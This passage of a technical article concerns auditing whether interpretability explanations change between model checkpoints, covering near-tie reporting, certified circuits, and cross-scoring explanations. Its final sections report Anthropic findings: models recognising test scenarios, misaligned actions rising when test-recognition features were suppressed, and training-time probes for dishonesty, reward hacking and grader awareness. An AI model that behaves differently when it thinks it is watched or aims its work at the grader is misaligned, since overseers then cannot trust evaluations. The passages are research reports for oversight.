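| 0.3 | 1.004 | 1.006 | {a, c} | {a, b} and {a, c} |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.010 | {a, c} | {a, c} |

Someone comparing the checkpoints at t = 0.2 and t = 0.3 would see no change. Between t = 0 and t = 0.5, the totals move by 0.0141, which is more than ε, and the reports share no pair. The guarantee is therefore limited over a long run, because each report can overlap with the next while the first and last have nothing in common.

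With two close candidates, the rule is the same as reporting every candidate within ε/√2 of the best. Soloff and colleagues prove that no other rule returns a single answer more often if it gives the same guarantee, always includes the best candidate, and treats all candidates alike.

They also protect the scores against changes in the training data by averaging over many models, each trained on a random subset. In their test, a small network sorted images from Fashion-MNIST into 10 types of clothing. They then trained 500 more models, each without a different one of the 60,000 training images, and compared their answers with the original model's. For each test image, instability is the share of these 500 removals after which the new answer had nothing in common with the old one. The table gives the highest instability among 10,000 test images.

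| Method | Correct label, given alone | Average number of labels | Worst instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, best label | 87.9% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One model, inflated rule | 87.3% | 1.015 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 models, best label | 89.3% | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 models, inflated rule | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0.000 |

Averaging and the inflated rule removed the instability only when used together. Adding the inflated rule to averaging lowered the share of single correct answers by 0.7 percentage points, but that share was still 0.7 points higher than for one model's best label. The main drawback was having to train 1,000 models.

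The theory matches this result only if we average over every possible subset. In that case, with the tolerance of 0.05 used here, at most 0.6% of removals could produce a disjoint answer. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (Adrian, Soloff and Willett, 2024) gives a version for a finite number of models, B, which adds a term proportional to 1/B. For 1,000 models, the bound is about 43, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. Bringing the added term down to 0.05 would take about 850,000 models. The observed zero is therefore encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at this scale.

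Adrian and colleagues apply the rule to whole sets of variables, which are closer to the selected sets in an explanation. A common alternative, stability selection, reruns a method on subsets of the data and keeps each variable that is selected often enough. If half the runs select {a, b} and the other half select {a, c}, stability selection with a 60% threshold returns {a}, which no run selected. The inflated rule returns both original sets, which shows that b and c are alternatives.

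For an auditor with two fixed checkpoints, the overlap guarantee is more useful than the theorems about training data because it holds for any two lists of scores and requires no retraining. But the report can become very long. If 10 SAE features are nearly tied for the last 5 places, there are 252 possible sets. A more practical report would list the clearly selected features and then the 10 nearly tied ones separately.

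### Voting over subsets of the examples

Circuits change when researchers use a different sample of prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running the same discovery algorithm on many random subsets of the examples. The procedure has three steps:

1. Delete each example with probability p, and repeat this 1,000 times to make 1,000 subsets.
2. Find a circuit for each subset and record which components it contains.
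3. Keep a component if it would appear in more than a share τ of such circuits, exclude it if it would be absent from more than τ, and otherwise abstain. A statistical test allows for the limited number of subsets.

Components on which the method abstains don't enter the final circuit. Anani and colleagues state that, with 99.9% confidence, every decision to keep or exclude a component stays the same after up to r edits to the examples, where

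r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The image experiments mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1.

The formula follows from a limit on how much the votes can change. With probability pʳ, random deletion removes all r edited examples and leaves the same subset as before. The vote for any component can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. For p = 0.6 and one edit, the limit is 0.4, so a component that started above 95% stays above 55% and keeps its majority.

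But a component stays in the circuit only if its vote stays above τ, which is stricter than keeping a majority. If its vote fell from 96% to 56%, the method would abstain and the component would drop out. The proof shows that the majority decision is stable, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that the circuit itself is. A component is guaranteed to stay above τ only if its original vote exceeds τ + 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, that is 135%, which is impossible.

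The language experiments have larger radii. For GPT-2 Small on Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.99 and τ = 0.90, which gives r = 50. Under the stricter condition, a component's place could be guaranteed for at most 10 edits, and 10 would require an original vote above 99.5%. There were 100 prompts, so a subset contained one prompt on average and would be empty 37% of the time. The votes therefore depend partly on how the program handles an empty subset.

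The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. The table shows the share of components in each circuit at its most accurate size, with the accuracy in brackets.

| Model and test | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet photographs | 78% | 70% (83%) | 34% (95%) |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 40% (60%) | 34% (94%) |
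| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 100% | 30% (100%) | 13% (100%) |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 100% | 4% (100%) | 1% (100%) |

For GPT-2 Small, voting removed more than half of the edges without losing any accuracy. The image results are harder to interpret, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuit 94%. Each image circuit represents one class, such as crocodiles, and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. High accuracy on this test therefore shows that the circuit favours its class, but doesn't show that it explains how the full model behaves.

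For images, Anani and colleagues' method took only 2.4 times as long as computing one ordinary circuit, because they stored each image's scores and reused them. But the method needs enough examples. With 50 images per class, certifying against 11 or more edits made the circuits noticeably less accurate, while with 1,000 images, certifying against even 59 edits worked well.

The certificate covers changes to the examples while the model stays fixed, so it doesn't predict what happens at the next checkpoint. Still, if a component wins almost every vote at one checkpoint and almost none at the next, a few unusual prompts are unlikely to be the reason for the difference.

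### Reporting groups instead of items

Two features can exchange importance while their total barely changes. In the three-feature example, the scores of b and c always add up to 0.81, so a report on the group {b, c} would stay the same along the whole path.

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested whether grouping also helps with training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. They trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks. The generator that made each task recorded the mechanisms it used, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. The researchers scored the tasks with four attribution methods, then combined the scores of tasks that shared a mechanism. They repeated this across seeds and checkpoints and measured the rank correlation between the results.

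To test faithfulness, they removed the 10% of tasks with the highest scores, retrained the model, and compared the drop in performance with the drop after removing random tasks. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Attribution method | Stability for single tasks | Stability for mechanisms | Extra loss compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
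| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 |

Grouping made all four methods slightly more stable. The comparison isn't exact, because one correlation compares rankings of 5,000 tasks and the other compares rankings of far fewer mechanisms. The results also combine seeds and checkpoints, so they don't show how much grouping helps between neighbouring checkpoints.

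The last column shows that a stable method may not identify the tasks that matter. TRAK's scores for mechanisms had a stability of 0.84, but removing its top tasks did barely more damage than removing random ones. For similarity of representations, removing its top tasks did less damage than removing random ones.

Grouping hides any change inside a group. If b's score rose to 0.81 and c's fell to zero, the total for {b, c} would still be 0.81, even though the model would have stopped using c. If an algorithm forms new groups at each checkpoint, the groups can also change abruptly, so researchers should choose the groups in advance and keep them the same.

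### Stability without sensitivity is useless

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect stability score, and so does a report that always lists every candidate. A stability score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of faithfulness and a test of whether the explanation changes when someone deliberately changes the model.

The lender's checkpoints are a small test of this kind. A useful report should stay the same for B, which barely differs from A, and change for C, which relies much more on length of employment.

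| Report to the applicant | From A to B | From A to C |
|---|---|---|
| The same four reasons for everyone | No change | No change |
| The four largest shortfalls | One reason replaced | The same reason replaced |
| The four largest, plus any within 0.5 points of the fourth | No change | Recent credit applications drops out |
| Combined shortfall for recent applications and employment | 10.3 both times | Rises from 10.3 to 15.0 |

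Only the last two reports pass. An applicant can't tell from the combined shortfall whether to stop applying for credit or stay in the job, so that report suits an auditor better. The report with a tolerance works because its tolerance of 0.5 points is between 0.1 and 3 points. With a tolerance below 0.1 points, it would give a false alarm for B. With one above 3 points, it would list all five factors at every checkpoint and miss the change in C.

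Tests on real models need planted changes of several sizes, because a method may detect a large change and miss a small one. Bouadi and colleagues kept the model fixed and instead made problems in the test data, such as missing values, gradually more severe, then checked whether the attribution to the matching mechanism increased. They report rank correlations of at least 0.63 over four or more levels of severity, although some mechanisms responded weakly or not at all. With four levels, a random order would exceed 0.63 one time in six, so a convincing test needs more levels or repeated runs.

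## How can an auditor tell a changed model from a changed selection?

When two checkpoints receive different explanations, an auditor can score each explanation on both models. If the two explanations score almost equally well on each model, only the selection has clearly changed. If the old explanation scores much worse on the new model than it did on the old one, the model has changed.

This test is the fifth step in the procedure below. Researchers have tried several of the steps separately, mostly on one model with different prompts. The full procedure is a synthesis, and nobody appears to have tested it on consecutive checkpoints.

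1. Use the same inputs, dictionary of features, baseline values and random seeds for both checkpoints.
2. Rerun the method on one checkpoint to learn how much its results vary when the model stays the same.
3. Compare scores and optimal values before comparing selected sets.
4. Report the gap at the cutoff and every near-tie.
5. Score the old explanation on the new model and the new explanation on the old model.
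6. Where possible, examine models between the two checkpoints to find where the selection changes.
7. Check the verdict with interventions and behavioural tests.

### Holding everything else still

Anything else that differs between the two analyses can also change the explanation. Sharing the inputs has a second benefit, which is that it removes much of the noise. Suppose a score varies between samples of prompts with a standard deviation of σ, and the two checkpoints' scores on the same sample have a correlation of ρ. The difference between the checkpoints then has a standard deviation of

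σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

With separate samples, ρ is zero and the result is 1.41σ. If the auditor uses the same prompts and the checkpoints respond so similarly that ρ is 0.95, the result is 0.32σ, so the auditor can detect a change less than a quarter as large.

A single shared seed could still give an unusual result at both checkpoints, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with several seeds and use each one on both models.

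Reruns measure the method's own noise, but they don't show how a harmless update would change the explanation. That requires a placebo. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used one in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, the revised version of their position paper. They fine-tuned several language models on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged people from seeking care, and trained a placebo model in the same way on correct medical advice.

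The smallest original model, with half a billion parameters, recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 prompts about emergencies. Harmful training lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the placebo, the interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3. If an explanation changes as much for the placebo as for the harmful model, the change doesn't explain the harmful advice. An outside auditor usually can't train a placebo and would have to ask the developer for one.

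### Values before names

An auditor should compare the scores first, because they often change smoothly where the selected set changes abruptly. If no score changes by more than it does between reruns, a difference between the selected sets is not evidence that the update changed anything.

If the optimal value falls, the method explains the new model less well, perhaps because an old dictionary lacks a feature that the new model uses. The individual scores may not show this. If the optimal value stays the same, the models may still differ, because two unrelated explanations can be equally good.

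When an auditor searches for the smallest circuit that passes a faithfulness test, the optimal value is the circuit's size, which can itself jump, as it did from 5 edges to 12 in the earlier example. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the size and comparing faithfulness, which in that example would have fallen only from 0.901 to 0.899.

An auditor can use the half-gap rule to judge whether a swap was likely by comparing the gap with the largest change in any score. If the report also lists near-ties, the auditor can check at the next audit whether a feature that looks new was already just below the cutoff a year earlier.

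### Scoring each explanation on both models

Write θ_A and θ_B for the two checkpoints, S_A and S_B for their explanations, and F for the objective. The two losses to compute are

old explanation on the new model: F(S_B; θ_B) − F(S_A; θ_B)

new explanation on the old model: F(S_A; θ_A) − F(S_B; θ_A).

Adding them and regrouping the terms gives

[F(S_B; θ_B) − F(S_B; θ_A)] + [F(S_A; θ_A) − F(S_A; θ_B)].

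Each bracket now contains a single explanation and measures how much its value differs between the models. If neither value changes by more than e, the two losses add up to at most 2e. A large total therefore can't come from the selection rule alone, because at least one explanation's value must have changed by at least half that total.

This separates the lender's checkpoints B and C, which produced the same four reasons for the refused applicant. The value of a set of reasons is its total shortfall. Under B, the reasons from A total 38.1 points and the reasons from B total 38.2, so the loss is 0.1. Under C, the reasons from A total 32.3 and the reasons from C total 39.3, so the loss is 7.0.

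Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, scored circuits in this way across different versions of a task, such as active and passive sentences, so their evidence concerns changed inputs rather than changed checkpoints. They compared 136 pairs of versions in three models. For each version, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit from the other version scored lower than the version's own circuit by more than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

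| Result | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Edge overlap would have been a poor substitute for this test because it was almost the same whether one circuit transferred or both did. The separate test prompts also matter because the explanation that scores best on one set of prompts does so partly by luck, and scoring it on the same prompts would exaggerate its lead over the borrowed one.

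Rai and colleagues suggest that when only one circuit transfers, either one mechanism contains the other or the two partly overlap. Knowing which circuit fails to transfer should also help when comparing checkpoints, although no study seems to have tested the following interpretations.

| Old explanation on the new model | New explanation on the old model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The selection changed |
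| Fails | Works | The model lost a mechanism |
| Works | Fails | The model gained a mechanism |
| Fails | Fails | One mechanism replaced another |

Large explanations can pass the test too easily. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A score of 0 meant a circuit did no better than an empty one, and 1 meant it matched the full model, though scores can fall outside this range. The circuit found for addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box questions. The circuit found for boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and only 2% of its edges were in neither specialised circuit. A circuit large enough to contain two mechanisms might therefore work at both checkpoints even if the model had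 switched mechanisms between them, so the auditor should repeat the test with smaller explanations.

Explanations can also transfer between clearly different models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) translated circuits between models of different sizes. In several cases, the best translated circuits were at least as faithful as circuits found directly in the target model.

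### One case, two verdicts

Suppose an auditor wants to know which attention heads a language model uses to choose the right verb. The method measures the faithfulness of every pair of heads and reports the most faithful pair. The table gives invented results for the leading candidates, with one number changed in the last column.

| Pair | Old model | New model | New model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
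| {a, b} | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| {a, c} | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| {b, c} | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The auditor runs the method on both models with the same prompts, baselines and seeds. It returns {a, b} for the old model and {a, c} for the new one, an overlap of 1/3.

Next, the auditor reruns the method on the old model with fresh prompts. {a, b} leads {a, c} by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If this variation is roughly normal, the method selects {a, c} in 31% of reruns. Two reruns on the same model therefore select different sets 43% of the time, and when they do, the overlap between the sets is also 1/3.

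No pair's faithfulness differs by more than 0.01 between the models, and the best value is 0.91 for both. The top two pairs are only 0.01 apart in each model, so this small movement was enough to reverse their order. Each explanation loses only 0.01 on the other model, well within the noise. The explanations therefore differ because the selection changed, and a better report for either checkpoint would be "a, with either b or c".

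In the altered case, the faithfulness of {a, b} on the new model is 0.55 instead of 0.90. The method still reports {a, b} and then {a, c}, the overlap is still 1/3, and the best value is still 0.91. The new explanation still loses only 0.01 on the old model, but the old explanation now loses 0.36 on the new model, 18 times the standard deviation between reruns. This shows that the model has changed. The old model could do the task with a and either b or c, while the new one needs c. The gap at the new checkpoint has also widened from 0.01 to 0.36, which an auditor would miss by looking only at the selected heads.

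### Between the checkpoints

An auditor with both sets of parameters can mix them:

θ_t = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B,

where t runs from 0 at the old model to 1 at the new one. Scoring both explanations along this path shows where the selection changes and what else changes there.

Suppose faithfulness changes linearly with t in the worked case. With the original numbers, {a, c} overtakes {a, b} halfway along the path. In the altered case, it does so at t = 0.027, when {a, b} has lost only 0.01 of the 0.36 it eventually loses. The swap therefore comes long before most of the change in the model, and an auditor who used it to date the change would look at the wrong part of the path. The auditor should instead plot the faithfulness of both explanations against t.

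Mixed models can behave unlike any real checkpoint. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two units along with their weights gives a second network with the same output. Averaging the two networks' weights gives each unit an incoming weight of zero, the average of 1 and −1, so the mixed network outputs 0 for every input.

Networks trained from different seeds often arrange their units differently, so mixing them is risky. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are less likely to have this problem, but the auditor should still check that the mixed models can do the task. Saved checkpoints from the actual run, when they exist, are better evidence than mixed models.

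Another option is to mix outputs. Anthropic did this with the logits, the scores a language model gives to each possible next token, of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and earlier models:

mixed logits = new + α × (new − old).

Setting α to −1 gives the old model, 0 gives the new one, and 1 exaggerates the difference between them. At α = 1, the responses described test scenarios as tests more frequently, and often sooner. Exaggerating the difference can expose a rare change in behaviour, but the mixture has no activations of its own, so it can't show where an internal explanation changes.

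### Testing the verdict

Cross-scoring covers only the components that either explanation selected. To check the verdict by intervention in the altered case, the auditor could disable head c in both models and leave everything else running. The new model should then make many more mistakes and the old model only a few more. If the new model still performs well without c, a head outside both explanations may be able to do the same job.

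To locate the effect of harmful medical training, Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced activations at the fine-tuned model's third-to-last layer with those of the original model during answer generation. This raised recommendations of urgent care by 11.8 percentage points. The reverse replacement lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points, while replacing activations at the third layer had no significant effect. They interpret these results as a causal effect specific to the late layer.

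However, the activation at a late layer carries the results of all the layers before it, so replacing it also undoes changes that fine-tuning made earlier in the network. The experiment therefore shows that an important change had happened by the third-to-last layer, but it may have happened anywhere after the third layer. Repeating the replacement at every layer would show where the effect first appears.

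The auditor can then check the verdict with behavioural tests. If only the selection changed, the two models should behave alike on a wide range of inputs, not only on the prompts used to produce the explanation. If the model changed, the auditor can look for inputs that depended on the lost mechanism. For instance, the altered model might still choose the right verb in short sentences but fail in long ones that only head b had handled.

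### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that comparing separate explanations isn't enough, and that the change itself should be explained. They start with a measure of behaviour, such as the rate of urgent-care recommendations. A behavioural shift occurs when this measure changes by more than a chosen threshold between consecutive checkpoints. The explanation should then take three things into account: the old model, the new model and the intervention that turned one into the other. They set ten requirements for such explanations, in four groups:

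- **Comparability:** measure both checkpoints in the same way, locate the change in specific parts of the model, and separate differences that accompany the shift from those that don't.
- **Validity:** get the same result with paraphrased prompts and new seeds, and use a placebo to show that the result is specific to the intervention.
- **Actionability:** make claims that an intervention could disprove, and identify something that developers can change.
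- **Monitoring:** find out when the change began, link each claim to its data and settings, and distinguish causal evidence from correlation.

Their medical example shows what an auditor can miss by explaining only the fine-tuned model. For one prompt, the word "headache" had the highest attribution in that model. After they subtracted the original model's attributions, "mild" had risen most in importance, and this held for three fine-tuning seeds. They also trained one SAE on activations from both models. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so an auditor looking only at that model would have had no reason to notice them.

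Behavioural tests are enough if an auditor only needs to know how often a model still recommends urgent care. But Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that these tests can't be used to predict future shifts or guide a targeted repair, so a model could pass an audit and fail after a minor update.

An explanation of a change is also a selection and can be just as unstable. Between the lender's checkpoints A and B, the shortfalls for four of the five factors changed by exactly 0.1 points, two up and two down, so any choice of the factor that changed most would be arbitrary. Between A and C, the shortfall for length of employment rose by 5.9 points and no other changed by more than 2.0, so the choice is clear. Subtracting one score from another also combines their errors, while the difference may be tiny. Lists of what changed most are therefore least reliable when the model has barely changed.

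The threshold for a behavioural shift partly answers this reply, because no explanation is due until the model's behaviour has changed substantially. But the threshold also excludes updates that change how a model does a task without changing how well it does it. The altered case could be one of these, since the new model might choose verbs as accurately as before. An auditor checking whether an old examination still holds needs to detect such updates too. Cross-scoring doesn't depend on a shift in behaviour.

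### Auditors without access to the model

Most of the procedure requires running both models, and some of it requires access to their parameters. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that someone who sees only inputs and outputs can still run matched tests and check whether the results are stable. But that person can't locate a change inside the network or replace its activations.

The auditor in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, NeurIPS 2024) has even less to work with, only a random sample of inputs with the model's decision and explanation for each. Rejected job applicants who pool their letters would have the same information. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model there, such as "everyone in this range of incomes and debts is refused". The auditor can check a rule only against other people in the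 sample who fall inside its region.

The amount of data an auditor needs therefore depends on how small the regions are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With too small a sample, any auditor will misjudge some combination of model and explanations at least a third of the time. They also give an auditing method that succeeds with a sample of about this order.

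In high dimensions, λ can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that coverage is less than one person in a billion.

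These results don't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region. They also don't apply to an auditor who can choose the inputs and so send many queries from a single region, though some of those queries might describe impossible people. For other auditors, comparing explanations before and after an update can't help much, because a difference could come from a changed model, a changed selection, or explanations that never matched the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only solution is a third party with greater access to the model.

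### Auditing a property that must survive updates

Some audits avoid the problem of selection by certifying a number. One such number is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. It involves no cutoff between competing explanations, so it changes only slightly if an update changes few decisions.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study how such an audit can remain valid when the owner changes the model. An earlier approach required the new model to make the same decisions on all the audited inputs. But those inputs determined the model so closely that the requirement ruled out almost any real update.

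In their framework, the owner instead tells the auditor which class of models a future update might come from. The auditor estimates the property for the current model, then looks for members of that class with the same value. A weak audit requires finding only one, while a strong audit requires finding all of them and no others, within a small tolerance. Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite class, given enough data. A lender might be able to specify such a class of scoring formulas in advance, but a developer of large language models would find it much harder to describe a class narrow enough to be useful.

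A model's parity can stay the same after an update that changes many people's decisions. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another. In each group, an update could reject 200 people who had been approved and approve 200 who had been rejected. The difference in approval rates would still be 10 percentage points, although 800 people would have received a different decision. Anyone who wants to know why those decisions changed would still need explanations.

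### Who chooses among near-ties?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that a company controls both its model and the set-up of its explanation method. This control is more valuable when several explanations are nearly tied, because the company can pick the one it prefers and defend it as almost the best.

In the unaltered worked case, a developer might want to report that nothing had changed. Each rerun on the new model has a 31% chance of returning the old pair, {a, b}, so five reruns would give an 84% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer could then report only a run that returned it, and readers would not know about the other four.

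The size of the gap limits this freedom. In the altered case, {a, b} is 0.36 behind on the new model, so no reasonable number of reruns would produce it. Auditors should therefore ask for the gap and the near-ties, and require developers to commit to the prompts, seeds and number of reruns before the update. A set-valued report that lists every near-tie would leave the developer less to choose.

### Legal duties and laboratory practice

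According to Ciaperoni and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires providers to keep risk-management logs, report serious incidents with evidence about their causes, and repeat the conformity assessment when a change alters a system's risk profile. On their account, providers must document what changed, but none of the duties they list prescribes a method of explanation, so the evidence could come from behavioural tests, internal features or both.

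To compare training snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained one SAE on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then ranked features by how much their average activation increased between an early snapshot and the final model. It also used two control datasets to help interpret the rankings. Feature activations barely changed on ordinary pretraining documents but changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, mostly in features for conversation formatting.

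A feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two of the four tests for misaligned behaviour, third on another and fifth on the last. The published table lists ten features for each dataset without the size of each increase, so readers can't tell how close the eleventh was. Anthropic also suppressed this feature and other directions linked to recognising tests while the model responded to 100 scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour. The rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8% or 9% for some directions, while suppressing ten random features produced none. The same interventions raised the rate further on the earlier snapshot. This comparison uses the same dictionary for both checkpoints and confirms the findings with interventions on each, although it depends on a single SAE.

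Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes continuous monitoring during training. The company trained probes to detect concepts chosen in advance, such as dishonesty and reward hacking, and ran them on every transcript for most of post-training. Because the list of concepts is fixed, no concept drops out when another's score rises. Selection still happened later, when an automated process filtered the highest-scoring transcripts and people reviewed only the most concerning ones.

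Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. Because the tool can invent things, Anthropic checked its results against probes. In some coding exercises, both methods found signs that the model represented how a grader would judge its work, even when its text mentioned no grader. According to the card, these signs increased during training. However, Anthropic ran this analysis on a version of the model that differs from the final Claude Mythos 5 in ways that could significantly change the results. Applying the finding to the released model would require another comparison between checkpoints.
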